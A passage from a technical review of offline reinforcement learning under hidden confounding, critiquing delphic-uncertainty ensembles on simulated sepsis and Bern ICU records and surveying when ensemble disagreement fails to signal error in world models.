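Repeated decisions give the ensemble evidence about unrecorded factors. A simulated patient is diabetic for the whole stay, so the doctor's choices at different steps are related. In the middle row of the table, doctors choose B for both of two decisions in the same stay in 17% of cases, compared with the 7% expected if they chose at random. If patients who received B earlier also respond differently to A later than other patients with the same recorded state, something unrecorded probably affects both the choices and the outcomes.

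The networks could pick up this pattern, so part of the rise with Γ may come from actually detecting the hidden factor. That detection would not carry over to a hidden factor that changes at random from one decision to the next, or to a problem with one decision per patient.

The formula that Pace and colleagues print for their value estimates could also produce the rise, because it divides by the probability that a world's doctors would choose the treatment. Suppose B works in half of all patients, of either type, and the two types are equally common. Doctors give B to half the patients overall, but Γ times as often to one type as to the other. For a new policy that gives B to half of everyone, the formula returns

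$$\frac{(\Gamma+1)^2}{8\,\Gamma}$$

| Γ in the world | 1 | 4 | 9 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate of B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 6.00 |

B works half the time in all four worlds, yet their estimates differ by a factor of twelve. If stronger confounding in the data leads the networks to fit worlds with larger and more varied values of Γ, the variance will rise even where the predicted outcomes are the same. Division would also inflate the spread most for treatments that the doctor chooses differently for diabetic patients, which could explain the vasopressor result. This explanation does not apply if the code averages over contexts without dividing.

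*Stable but Hidden* (2026), which studies a different kind of gap in training data, distinguishes the ambiguity that the data allow from the disagreement within a finite set of fitted models. It proves that the models can agree completely even when the ambiguity is large. If every model fits the data, their disagreement can never exceed the ambiguity. But the printed formula gives a success rate of 139%, which is outside any allowed range, so this limit does not hold and the measured variance can be too large as well as too small.

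### Returns in the simulator

The strongest evidence for the method is how its policies performed. In a simulator, a researcher can run a policy on new patients and count how many recover, instead of estimating recovery from old records. Pace and colleagues did this at Γ = 46 and scaled the results from 0 to 100. The margins are 95% intervals over ten training runs.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
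| Learning by trial and error in the simulator | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning with the delphic penalty on the target | 54.9 ± 4.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning with delphic weighting | 44.7 ± 4.2 |
| Imitation with delphic weighting | 39.6 ± 4.1 |
| Imitation of the doctor | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
| Delphic penalty, using only worlds with Γ up to 46 | 32.7 ± 4.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 ± 3.5 |
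| Conservative Q-learning, history added to the value estimates | 26.9 ± 3.1 |
| Delphic threshold | 24.6 ± 3.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning, history added to values and policy | 23.5 ± 2.0 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 18.5 ± 2.4 |
| Lowest value in any world | 18.1 ± 2.0 |

The penalty raised the return of conservative Q-learning by 24 points, which closed about two thirds of the gap to a program that could experiment. Imitation beat every ordinary offline method in the table. This fits the explanation that the offline methods learned misleading values, since an imitator does not estimate values.

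Weighting improved conservative Q-learning by about 14 points but made almost no difference to imitation. The threshold and the worst-world rule both did worse than using no delphic uncertainty at all. Whether the variance helped therefore depended on how the program used it.

Pace and colleagues also tried methods that train on imagined episodes, with and without delphic uncertainty, but none ever did better than a random policy. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos argue that conventional model learning is inconsistent in this setting, meaning that even unlimited data would not correct its errors. But that alone would not explain such poor results, because conservative Q-learning did better with the same kind of confounded data.

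The table does not show why the penalty works. It does not include the same algorithm with a penalty based on an ordinary ensemble, or with a penalty of similar size on arbitrary actions. Either might also have led the program to avoid bad choices in this simulator. For example, giving vasopressors alone might be a mistake for reasons unrelated to how the ensemble models diabetes, and then any penalty on that action would help.

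### Discarding the worlds that broke the limit

Methods from *sensitivity analysis* assume a limit on how strongly a hidden factor can influence decisions. Pace and colleagues imposed such a limit on the ensemble by discarding every world with a Γ above 46, the true value in the simulator. Only two of the ten worlds remained, and the return surprisingly fell from 54.9 to 32.7, about the same as with no delphic penalty (see the table).

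The discarded worlds all exaggerated how much the doctor's choices depended on diabetes. If the method works by representing what might be true, using a correct assumption to remove worlds that can't be true should give a better picture of the uncertainty.

Pace and colleagues attribute the loss to a poorer estimate of delphic uncertainty, and a variance computed from two worlds is indeed very noisy. Dividing by the number of worlds also makes it half the true variance on average. Γ is a strict filter too, since one extreme prediction in a rarely visited state is enough to disqualify an otherwise accurate world.

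We would also expect this result if the useful part of the penalty came from the exaggerated worlds. A world with a very high Γ gives some treatments tiny probabilities, and dividing by them makes the variance large. Removing such worlds would then remove most of the penalty.

To help tell these explanations apart, one could keep two of the ten worlds at random and see whether the return falls as far, or train more worlds until ten satisfy the limit. Re-tuning λ would matter in both cases, since a smaller variance needs a larger λ to have the same effect. Until someone runs such a test, it's hard to credit the 24-point gain to a good approximation of the compatible set.

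### The size of the penalty

The average variances that Pace and colleagues plot for the simulator, about 0.001 or less, look far too small to have caused that gain. Vasopressors alone had the highest average of any treatment, at about 0.0004. If a few extreme cases caused the gain, they would have to be particular states rather than a particular treatment.

The variances were more likely rescaled, as the aleatoric figures suggest. When Pace and colleagues gave the final reward a variance of 0.4, the aleatoric variance of the return should have been roughly 0.3 or more, even after discounting over 20 steps. The plotted value is around 0.0004. Either the plot uses a different scale from the rewards, or the networks predicted far too narrow a range of outcomes.

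The results for different values of λ also suggest another scale. Pace and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10 and describe the high end as excessively pessimistic, with a penalty that outweighs any possible reward. On the original scale, a variance of 0.0004 and a λ of 10 would give a penalty of 0.004 per step, or 0.08 over a full stay, which is small compared with the difference of 2 between the rewards for recovery and death.

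The scale matters because without it a reader can't work out how much pessimism the successful policy applied.

It is also unclear whether Pace and colleagues used the hidden variables when choosing λ. They selected it by *fitted Q-evaluation*, a form of off-policy evaluation that repeatedly applies the Bellman target to the policy being evaluated. For the real hospital data, they also use a version of this technique that has access to the hidden variables. If the selection of λ had that access too, it relied on information that a hospital would not have. If not, bias in the records could have led to a λ that was too small. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, but the delphic method had one more setting to tune.

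### Real records with variables removed

For the test on real data, Pace and colleagues used HiRID, a public dataset of more than 33,000 stays in the intensive-care unit of Bern University Hospital. They reduced each stay to at most 20 hourly steps. The program decided whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. Each hour of circulatory failure scored −1, the hour after recovery scored +2, and every other hour scored +1.

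Nobody knows what the Bern doctors noticed but did not record, so Pace and colleagues hid some of the recorded variables, such as age, weight and type of diagnosis, from the program. They could then use the hidden variables to check its policies. They hid 14 variables together, then single ones, and also ran the test with nothing hidden.

| Hidden | Γ | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty | Imitation |
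|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 | 59.6 ± 0.8 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 | 64.7 ± 0.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 | 61.8 ± 0.9 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 13.2 | 58.6 ± 0.9 | 62.7 ± 1.1 | 60.6 ± 0.7 |
| Weight | 8.3 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 66.3 ± 0.9 | 64.2 ± 1.0 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 65.9 ± 1.0 | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 64.0 ± 0.9 |
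| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 ± 0.7 | 66.8 ± 1.1 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Nothing | 1 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 |

The penalty improved on conservative Q-learning by 2.1 to 6.1 points in all seven tests with a Γ above 11. In the other nine tests, including the one with nothing hidden, the difference was between −1.2 and +1.4. The gains are much smaller than in the simulator, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Hiding all 14 variables lowered conservative Q-learning's score by about 9 points, and the penalty recovered a third of that loss.

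The gain was largest for neurological diagnosis and less than half as large when all 14 variables were missing, so it did not keep growing with Γ. Γ is a crude measure here. To calculate it, Pace and colleagues sorted patient-hours into five bands of illness severity and compared how often doctors gave each treatment to, for example, older and younger patients in the same band. But the program uses about 200 variables, and some of them, such as kidney function, partly reveal a patient's age. A Γ of 48 for age therefore does not mean that doctors were 48 times as likely to give a treatment to one of two patients with identical charts.

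Delphic uncertainty rose more when age or neurological diagnosis was missing than when orthopaedic diagnosis was missing. But removing an informative column also makes doctors' choices look more varied among patients who seem alike, which can widen the range of values compatible with the data even without confounding.

#### How the scores were calculated

Pace and colleagues could not try these policies on patients, so every score in the table is an estimate. It comes from a *doubly robust* formula, which combines a prediction of a policy's value with a correction from the recorded rewards:

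$$\hat V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s,z)}\,\big\{r-Q(s,a,z)\big\}+Q(s,\pi(s),z)\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for the variables hidden from the program. The last term is the predicted value of the action the new policy would take. The rest compares a recorded reward with its prediction, and gives more weight to cases in which the new policy would choose the same action as the doctor. An estimate from such a formula can be right even if one of the two fitted models, $Q$ or $\hat\pi_b$, is wrong.

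The correction as printed leaves out the estimated value of the next state, which the usual version adds to $r$. The term is needed because $Q$ is the total reward for the rest of the stay, while $r$ is the reward for one hour. Without it, a policy identical to the doctors' would get a score equal to the average reward for a single hour. The code may well include the term.

The more serious limitation is that the evaluation corrects only for the 14 variables that Pace and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that other unrecorded information also affects treatment and outcomes, but set it aside because they cannot evaluate it. Γ = 1 in the last row therefore means only that they hid no variables themselves. The Bern doctors still saw things that never reached the record, and a policy that handled those well would get no credit for it in the table. The test shows that the penalty can partly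 make up for missing columns of a dataset, but these records can't be used to test whether it also protects against what doctors noticed at the bedside and did not record.

#### What the policy recommended

Pace and colleagues suggested that the delphic penalty might keep a policy close to what doctors do. In 12 of the 16 tests, the policy with the penalty did stay closer to the doctors than plain conservative Q-learning, though often by only one or two percentage points. But with age hidden, it chose a different action from the doctor in 32.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% for conservative Q-learning and 12.8% for imitation.

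The program differed most from the doctors in treating patients who were very ill but not in the most extreme group. It tended to prescribe less fluid and fewer vasopressors for these patients than the doctors did. Pace and colleagues consider this reasonable for a program that is unsure about side effects. One of the doctors they consulted said something similar about treating a patient when information is missing.

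But policies that learn from confounded records also typically undertreat severely ill patients, as in the sepsis research of Gottesman and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. The undertreatment here could therefore reflect either caution or bias. The estimated scores favour caution as the explanation, as far as the evaluation can be trusted.

### Six clinicians

Pace and colleagues also wanted a check that did not rely on estimated returns. They recruited six clinicians in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, from junior doctors to heads of department, and showed them 45 invented patient histories. For each history, the clinician compared a treatment from the imitation policy with one from either the delphic method or conservative Q-learning, without knowing the source of either.

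With all 14 variables missing, the clinicians preferred the delphic method's choice to the imitator's about 58% of the time, and conservative Q-learning's choice to the imitator's about 41% of the time. With no variables missing, they preferred the imitator's choice to both, which makes sense because an imitator with full information does roughly what doctors do.

The result is favourable, but the sample is small. If all six clinicians judged all 45 cases, they made 270 judgements. The study compared two methods at five levels of confounding, so each figure would rest on 27 judgements if they were divided evenly. The standard error of a percentage based on 27 judgements is nearly 10 points, so 58% would be within one standard error of 50%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

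The cases were also unusual. Pace and colleagues built each patient history by drawing every measurement at random from the dataset, which can produce combinations that no real patient would have. They then kept only the histories on which the methods disagreed. This makes the comparison efficient, but the percentages don't measure how often a doctor would approve of the policy in ordinary practice.

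The clinicians also had no more information about the hidden variables than the program did, so they could only say which treatment seemed sensible without that information. Their answers cannot show which treatment would have saved more patients.

### Later tests of related methods

Later research supports the view that ordinary pessimism is not enough. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) concludes that values learned by conservative Q-learning cannot handle unobserved confounding, which it treats as a separate problem from untried actions. Conservative Q-learning also did worse than imitation in the sepsis simulator.

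Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tested a rival approach on a much larger scale in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained programs on twelve Atari games by having them watch an expert, with part of the screen hidden from the programs. In the table-tennis game Pong, for instance, the expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A program that can't see the opponent therefore overestimates how good shots to the centre are.

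Li and colleagues' program values each action as if the unseen part of the game were as unfavourable as the record allows. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, it averaged 1.04 over the twelve games and beat the expert in seven. Two ordinary programs that learned from the same expert averaged about 0.1. A third, which practised on the covered screen by itself, reached 0.13, but began to improve when the researchers trained it for longer.

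In the simulated ward, by contrast, assuming the worst world gave the lowest return of all the methods compared. But Pace and colleagues took the lowest value from ten trained networks, so one badly fitted network could decide the result, whereas Li and colleagues calculated a lower bound directly from the record, without an ensemble.

The games also suited a cautious player. Li and colleagues covered parts of the screen that the expert looked at but did not need for winning, at least in Pong, so a good policy existed without the hidden information. In sepsis treatment, not knowing whether a patient has diabetes can make the best available policy worse. Li and colleagues' program could also keep getting new examples from the expert during a million steps of training, while the sepsis dataset had 10,000 steps in total.

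Their main comparison tests their bound only against versions of standard deep Q-learning, which have no protection against confounding. The results show that such protection can matter a great deal, but not whether their bound works better than the delphic penalty. Comparing the two directly would require running both methods on the same records and using the same information to choose their settings.

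## When the models agree and are all wrong

If worlds compatible with the data disagree about a treatment, at least one of them is wrong and the value estimate is suspect. Agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate than disagreement is against it, because the data may have settled the question or the ensemble may lack the worlds that would have disagreed.

### Why disagreement can only understate the range

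Harry Sevi and Joonatan Laulainen work this out in *Stable but Hidden* for a problem in materials science. Suppose a laboratory has measured many materials that contain nickel or cobalt, but none that contain both, and wants to predict how well a mixture would work as a catalyst. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of the two elements in a material, and let $g$ be a model that fits every measurement. Then

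$$g(x) + c\,x_1x_2$$

fits them equally well for any number $c$, because $x_1x_2$ is zero whenever either element is absent. For a mixture, however, the prediction depends on $c$, and further measurements of materials that lack one of the elements give no information about it.

Their Corollary 2 compares two quantities. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the largest difference between the predictions of any two models that fit the data and that the analyst considers possible. $D_{\text{ens}}$ is the largest difference between any two members of the ensemble. If every member is one of those possible models, then

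$$D_{\text{ens}} \le D_{\text{all}}$$

simply because the members are a selection from a larger set. Now suppose that $c$ could be anything from $-C$ to $C$, but every member has $c=0$ and they all extend $g$ to mixtures in the same way. Then

$$D_{\text{ens}} = 0 \quad\text{while}\quad D_{\text{all}} \ge 2C\,\lVert x_1x_2\rVert$$

where $\lVert x_1x_2\rVert$ is the root-mean-square size of $x_1x_2$ over the mixtures of interest. Raising $C$ makes the true ambiguity as large as one likes, and the ensemble still shows no disagreement.

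Sevi and Laulainen study missing combinations, but their argument also applies to hidden confounders. In the two-world example, the records are consistent with any success rate from 0.3 to 0.8 if everyone receives A. If every model in an ensemble assumes that A would have worked as well in the patients who received B as it did in those who received A, they all predict 0.6 and the disagreement is zero.

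The inequality applies to the range but not to the variance. The predictions of two models at the ends of A's range have three times the variance of predictions spread evenly over it, so an ensemble can overstate the delphic variance for a particular prior. But as long as the ensemble's members fit the data, their predictions can't differ by more than the width of the range.

A wide range doesn't mean the models are wrong, either, since the true $c$ might be zero. Sevi and Laulainen used four sets of about 2,200 catalysts each to test whether disagreement predicts errors. Each set had six elements, which gave 60 pairs in total. For each pair, they trained models on materials that lacked at least one of the two elements and tested them on materials that contained both. Three kinds of model ranked the pairs by difficulty in almost the same order.

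Disagreement in a seven-model ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the difficulty of pairs, but difficulty was defined by the errors of three kinds of model that were also in the ensemble. When Sevi and Laulainen used different kinds of model to measure disagreement and difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.04. The interval runs from −0.42 to 0.49, so some real relationship may remain, but nobody could rely on it to find the difficult pairs.

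### A world in which B is confounded

In the two-world example, the delphic penalty favours B because both worlds give B a success rate of 0.5. But another world fits the same records and makes B the doubtful treatment. From here on, "World 3" refers to this world, not to the variant of World 2 that had that name earlier.

| World 3 | First type of patient | Second type of patient |
|---|---|---|
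| Share of patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the doctor chooses A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that A succeeds | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability that B succeeds | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Treatment A works equally well in everyone. B almost never works in the first type of patient, and doctors mostly avoid giving it to them. Among the patients who do receive B, nine in ten are of the second type, so the recorded success rate is

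$$0.1\times0.05 + 0.9\times0.55 = 0.50$$

Half of all patients receive each treatment, and A succeeds in 60% of those who receive it, so the records have exactly the same distribution as in Worlds 1 and 2. But if a hospital gives everyone B, the success rate is

$$0.5\times0.05 + 0.5\times0.55 = 0.30$$

The next table shows how the penalty changes with the selection of worlds, all equally weighted. As before, the program starts from the recorded rates of 0.60 and 0.50 and subtracts $\lambda$ times the delphic variance.

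| Worlds in the ensemble | Delphic variance of A | Delphic variance of B | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | 0 | A |
| 1 and 2 | 0.01 | 0 | B if λ is above 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.01 | A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 | A |

With all three worlds, the penalty lowers both treatments' values by the same amount, so A keeps its lead of 0.10 however large $\lambda$ is. The worst-world rule also switches from B, its choice with Worlds 1 and 2, to A, because A's lowest value across all three worlds is 0.40 and B's is 0.30. If World 2 is the true one, A is still the worse treatment, and the penalty no longer protects patients from it.

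All four ensembles fit the records perfectly, so an analyst can't use fit to choose which row to use. Including every compatible world doesn't restore the preference for B. B's success rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 given the records, a range as wide as A's, and spreading the worlds evenly over these ranges gives each treatment a variance of about 0.021. The penalty favoured B only because the ensemble included a world in which A's results are confounded and none in which B's are.

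Leaving out World 3 can be reasonable if, for example, a pharmacologist knows that nothing a doctor can see at the bedside affects how well B works. If the training procedure never reaches World 3, the penalty is the same, but nobody has given a reason for the omission.

### What the spread of an ordinary ensemble measures

An ordinary ensemble has no hidden factor, so its members cannot represent World 2 or World 3. Young proves two theorems, for opposite training conditions, about what the spread of such an ensemble measures. In both, the spread depends on how the networks were trained, not on how much remains unknown.

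To see the first result, imagine a hidden flip of a fair coin and two places, A and B. In A, outcomes are random and independent of the coin. In B, the probability of success is 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails. All the data come from A, and the task is to predict outcomes in B. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed can do no better than to predict success with probability 0.5.

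Young shows that disagreement collapses to zero as training continues, for any number of members, under three conditions:

- The networks can represent the best available prediction, and no other prediction has an equally good average score.
- With enough training, each network gets as close as one likes to that prediction, whatever its random starting point.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all members predict the same thing.

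These conditions suit networks trained on a large number of simulated problems, where the average score covers both places. In an ensemble that represented the doubt correctly, half the members would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9. But a prediction of 0.5 scores best, so training moves every member to 0.5, and the spread that represented the doubt disappears.

Young checked this by using ensembles of eight small networks to estimate how much information, in natural-log units, knowing the coin would add about the outcome. The true figure is 0.368 throughout training, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training increased 3,000-fold.

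The same would happen to networks trained on simulated hospitals, half from World 1 and half from World 2. Every network would learn to predict a success rate of 0.5 for A if everyone receives it, the average of 0.6 and 0.4. The delphic variance is 0.01, but the variance across the networks would be zero.

The other theorem covers *interpolation*, in which a model has more adjustable weights than data points and fits the data exactly. Young considers a linear model, data without noise, and gradient descent in very small steps from random starting weights. Many settings of the weights fit equally well. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, and in all other directions each member keeps its random starting values. At a new input $x_\star$, the variance across members is therefore

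$$\sigma_0^2\,\lVert P x_\star\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the starting weights, and $P$ removes the part of $x_\star$ that the training inputs cover.

A Bayesian who believes that the true weights have variance $\sigma_p^2$ would compute a variance of $\sigma_p^2\lVert P x_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is $\sigma_0^2\lVert P x_\star\rVert^2$, which is wrong by a factor of $(\sigma_0/\sigma_p)^2$. If the starting weights are ten times too small, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of what it should be. With 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 models, Young found that actual ensembles matched the formula for their variance with a median error of 1.9%. They matched the Bayesian answer only when $\sigma_0$ equaled $\sigma_p$.

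The factor $\lVert P x_\star\rVert$ is larger for inputs that the data cover poorly, so an ensemble can rank inputs by coverage even when the size of its variance is arbitrary. But this can't help with treatment A. The records contain plenty of patients on A, so the factor is zero and the variance is too.

Young also points to a solution from earlier research on ensembles. If each member's starting weights are drawn from the prior, and training keeps the member anchored to them, the members become samples from the Bayesian posterior. Their spread is then meaningful, but only because someone has chosen a prior, just as someone has to choose how much weight to give Worlds 1 and 2.

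Neither theorem formally covers the networks of Pace and colleagues, which are nonlinear and include a hidden context. But the spread among those networks may also have little to do with which worlds are possible.

### A slippery floor

In practice, disagreement between ensemble members is often a useful sign of error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of networks that replace slow engineering simulations. For the airflow around cars, the ensembles' uncertainty was generally higher where their errors were larger. But they also warn that if the members learn highly correlated solutions, the uncertainty estimate is narrow even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

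Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a case of this in DINO-WM, a world model for robots. DINO-WM uses a *frozen* image encoder, a network that someone else has already trained and that no longer changes. The encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called *features*, and a smaller network predicts the next features from recent ones and the robot's action. In the test task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a simulated table.

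Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors and measured how much their predictions differed. To measure errors in physical terms, they trained another small network to read the block's position from the features. They then changed the simulated world partway through an episode and compared each result with the same episode run without the change. The table gives the ratios for predictions one step ahead.

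| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove of the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00, then × 0.74 two steps later |
| Different lighting, same physics | No change | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictors made much larger errors and agreed more closely. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal episodes went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting increased disagreement the most, although it had no effect on how anything moved.

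This seems to happen because the predictors don't use the block's motion. Each one receives three recent images and the pusher's position and velocity, so it can only get the block's motion from the images. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the newest one, which removed all signs of movement from the images. On the slippery floor, this changed the predictors' errors by less than 3%. Replacing the older images with ones from a different episode raised the errors by 6% to 65%, so the predictors do use the older images, but not to determine how the block is moving.

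A separate classifier could tell the slippery floor from the normal one fairly well using the same features, so the information was available to the predictors. But friction never varied in the training data, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it. Fitting those data well didn't require learning anything about sliding, and none of the three predictors learned it.

The ensemble had only three members, each trained for roughly 5% as many steps as the publicly released model. Better-trained members might disagree less overall and set off the alarm at different rates. But comparing paired episodes cancels such a general shift, and the released model also failed to account for the block's motion. The position-reading network was off by about 5 pixels, compared with a typical block error of 8, but correcting for this raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. A larger limitation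 is that Khan and Šiljak tested only one task and one kind of world model.

This failure differs from hidden confounding. Friction was constant throughout training, so it can't have influenced the recorded actions, and their recorded effects were correct for the floor as it was before it changed. In the hospital, only the rule for choosing treatments changes, but the recorded comparison between A and B may have been misleading from the start. In both cases, no member of the ensemble can represent the alternative, so the members can't disagree about it.

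A robot can also use a better signal, the gap between the prediction and the next real observation, which doubled on the slippery floor. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) reports an alarm based on such a gap, also with DINO-WM. It went off for all 113 changes in the tests and never in unchanged conditions. A hospital can't use this signal in advance, because every compatible world predicts the old records equally well. The gap would appear only once patients were being treated under the new policy.

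### Disagreement in imagined episodes

Pessimistic methods such as MOPO apply their penalty to episodes that the world model imagines, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement tracks error much less closely as these episodes get longer, even when the world hasn't changed. Its rank correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15.

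Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a worse problem in the type of world model behind Dreamer, a widely used program that learns from images. These models compress past observations into an internal state with a memory. Berger and colleagues trained them on four simulated tasks, five times each, and measured disagreement among five one-step predictors. They then had the models predict 50 steps ahead, starting from familiar states and from unfamiliar ones where the predictors disagreed most.

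When imagined episodes started from the unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the level seen from familiar ones. Over the same period, the imagined body positions moved further from what the simulator produced with the same actions. Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined episodes drifting towards situations that were common in training. Once an episode reaches such a situation, all the predictors agree, even though the real robot would be somewhere else. By contrast, when an ensemble worked directly with positions and velocities, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

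The predicted rewards in the imagined episodes were also too high, probably because the robot was doing well in the situations that were common in training. This is especially harmful for a pessimistic method, because the penalty shrinks in the same places where the estimated reward is inflated.

Berger and colleagues base the idea of a pull mainly on two-dimensional plots of the internal states, and they present it as an observation that still needs a formal account. The observation doesn't hold for every kind of world model. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, although it became less useful for identifying the larger errors.

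How well disagreement predicts error also depends on which actions the robot takes. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors with a frozen image encoder on a simulated running cheetah. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 with actions from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 with random actions. Disagreement therefore gave almost no information about error when the policy acted very differently from the one in the data. The test measured errors in features, and Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement tracks these much better than physical errors.

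Adding a penalty for distance from the training data did not reliably help. When Vakalis gave disagreement and distance equal weight, the ranking of errors improved slightly for the original five predictors but got slightly worse for two other types of world model, where the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. Disagreement alone was therefore the safer choice.

Vakalis also tested directly whether world models predict the effects of actions. Three models of one type could represent the cheetah's current speed, but they predicted how changing an action would affect that speed five steps later less accurately than if they had assumed no effect. Five models of another type did better but still fell well short of what was achievable.

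Good reward predictions would not rule out such errors. Across five sizes of a third type of model, reward error was small and nearly constant, while the cheetah's actual performance fell as the models' errors in predicting the effects of actions grew. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can fit the rewards well and still be a poor guide to a new policy.

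### Training models to disagree

The simplest response is to use a larger ensemble. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses 100 world models in its main experiments, on the grounds that five are too few for long imagined episodes. But if the training procedure never produces a world like World 3, a hundred models will agree about B just as five do.

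Another option is to train the models to disagree. Suppose every training photo of a waterbird shows it over water. A classifier could succeed by recognizing either the bird or the water, and we can't tell from the labelled photos which one it has learned. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, which trains several classifiers together to fit the labelled photos. An extra term in the training loss makes their predictions on a second, unlabelled set as independent of one another as possible, so one may rely on the bird and another on the water. Someone then labels a few of the photos on which the classifiers disagree most, and the program keeps the classifier that gets the most right.

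*D-BAT*, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), adds models one at a time. The second model has to fit the training data, but its loss is higher when it agrees with the first on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution.

Neither method can be applied directly to a hidden confounder, because both need inputs on which the models can disagree, such as a waterbird on land. The two-world example has no such inputs. The patients who would receive A under the new policy look exactly like those in the records, and any model that predicts success from the record must give 0.6 for them. Training two such models to disagree would only make them fit the data worse.

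The models have to include a hidden factor, and the analyst has to push apart their predictions of what happens when everyone receives A. Two models that still fit the records could then predict values as far apart as 0.3 and 0.8. But an analyst who did this only for A would repeat the problem with Worlds 1 and 2, because A would look doubtful and B would look safe. The analyst has to do the same for every treatment under consideration, which for B would push the predictions to 0.25 and 0.75.

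After this kind of training, the models are at the ends of the range only because training put them there, so variance is no longer a sensible summary. Their positions do not imply that the two extremes are equally likely, or that the values between them are impossible.

### Searching for the extremes

If only the ends of the range matter, an analyst can search directly for the compatible worlds in which a policy has its lowest and highest values. The analyst then doesn't have to decide how many members an ensemble needs or how to weight them.

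However, the extreme worlds are often hard to believe. For A to succeed in only 30% of patients, doctors would have to give A to every patient of one type and to none of the other. A would succeed in 60% of the first type and never in the second, and the confounding strength Γ would be infinite. Few clinicians would accept such a world, and a search that allows it returns a range too wide to guide a decision. To narrow the range, someone has to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor can influence treatment.

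The search can also fail with neural networks, because training may stop before it reaches the most extreme world. The range is then too narrow, as it is with an ensemble. Limited data widen the range instead, because no world will match a finite set of records exactly and the analyst has to allow some misfit. If the tolerance lets A's recorded success rate be anywhere from 58% to 62%, the range for A grows from 0.30–0.80 to 0.29–0.81. In a problem with many states and decisions, these small allowances could add up.

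### Changing what the models can represent

Khan and Šiljak argue that more variety among the ensemble's members would not have solved their problem. Giving the models different starting points or training them to disagree changes how they extrapolate from the information they use, but none of the predictors used the block's motion. They suggest giving predictors the object's motion directly, or having them estimate friction from the last few moments. Some controllers for legged robots already do something similar with about half a second of history. Khan and Šiljak have not yet tested whether either change would restore a useful warning.

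They also expect that training with several levels of friction would fix this failure. But some other property, perhaps the weight of the block, would still be constant in the training data, so training would not push the predictors to learn about it.

The hidden context in the networks of Pace and colleagues is a change of this kind for confounding, but it helps less than the change does for a robot. A robot that can track the block will find out that the floor is slippery, but a model with a hidden context can't learn from the records which of Worlds 1, 2 and 3 is true, even though it can represent all three.

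An analyst can test an ensemble for gaps by building, by hand, other worlds that fit the same records. World 3 takes only a few numbers to specify. If an ensemble trained on the records puts B at 0.50 with almost no spread, and World 3 fits those records with B at 0.30, then the ensemble's confidence in B comes from how it was built. A clinician could suggest which hidden factors to try. Passing the test would rule out only the gaps someone thought to look for.

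## Bounding the value instead of averaging over an ensemble

In simple problems, a formula gives the lowest and highest values of a treatment, so an analyst doesn't have to build or search for extreme worlds. The range between them is called the *identified interval*, and its width depends on what the analyst assumes about the hidden factor.

### Assuming nothing about the hidden factor

The economist Charles Manski published bounds in 1990 that assume only that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. In the two-world example, they are the ranges given earlier, 0.30 to 0.80 for A and 0.25 to 0.75 for B. In general, if a share $P(a)$ of patients received treatment $a$ and it succeeded in a share $r_a$ of them, then

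$$P(a)\,r_a \;\le\; \text{success rate if everyone receives } a \;\le\; P(a)\,r_a + 1 - P(a)$$

With two treatments, these bounds can never show which is better. The advantage of A over B could be anything from $0.30-0.75=-0.45$ to $0.80-0.25=0.55$. Whatever the records contain, that range has a width of 1 and includes zero, because the treatment each patient did not receive might have worked or failed. Namkoong and colleagues therefore call Manski's bounds too conservative for choosing between actions.

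### Limiting what the doctors could have known

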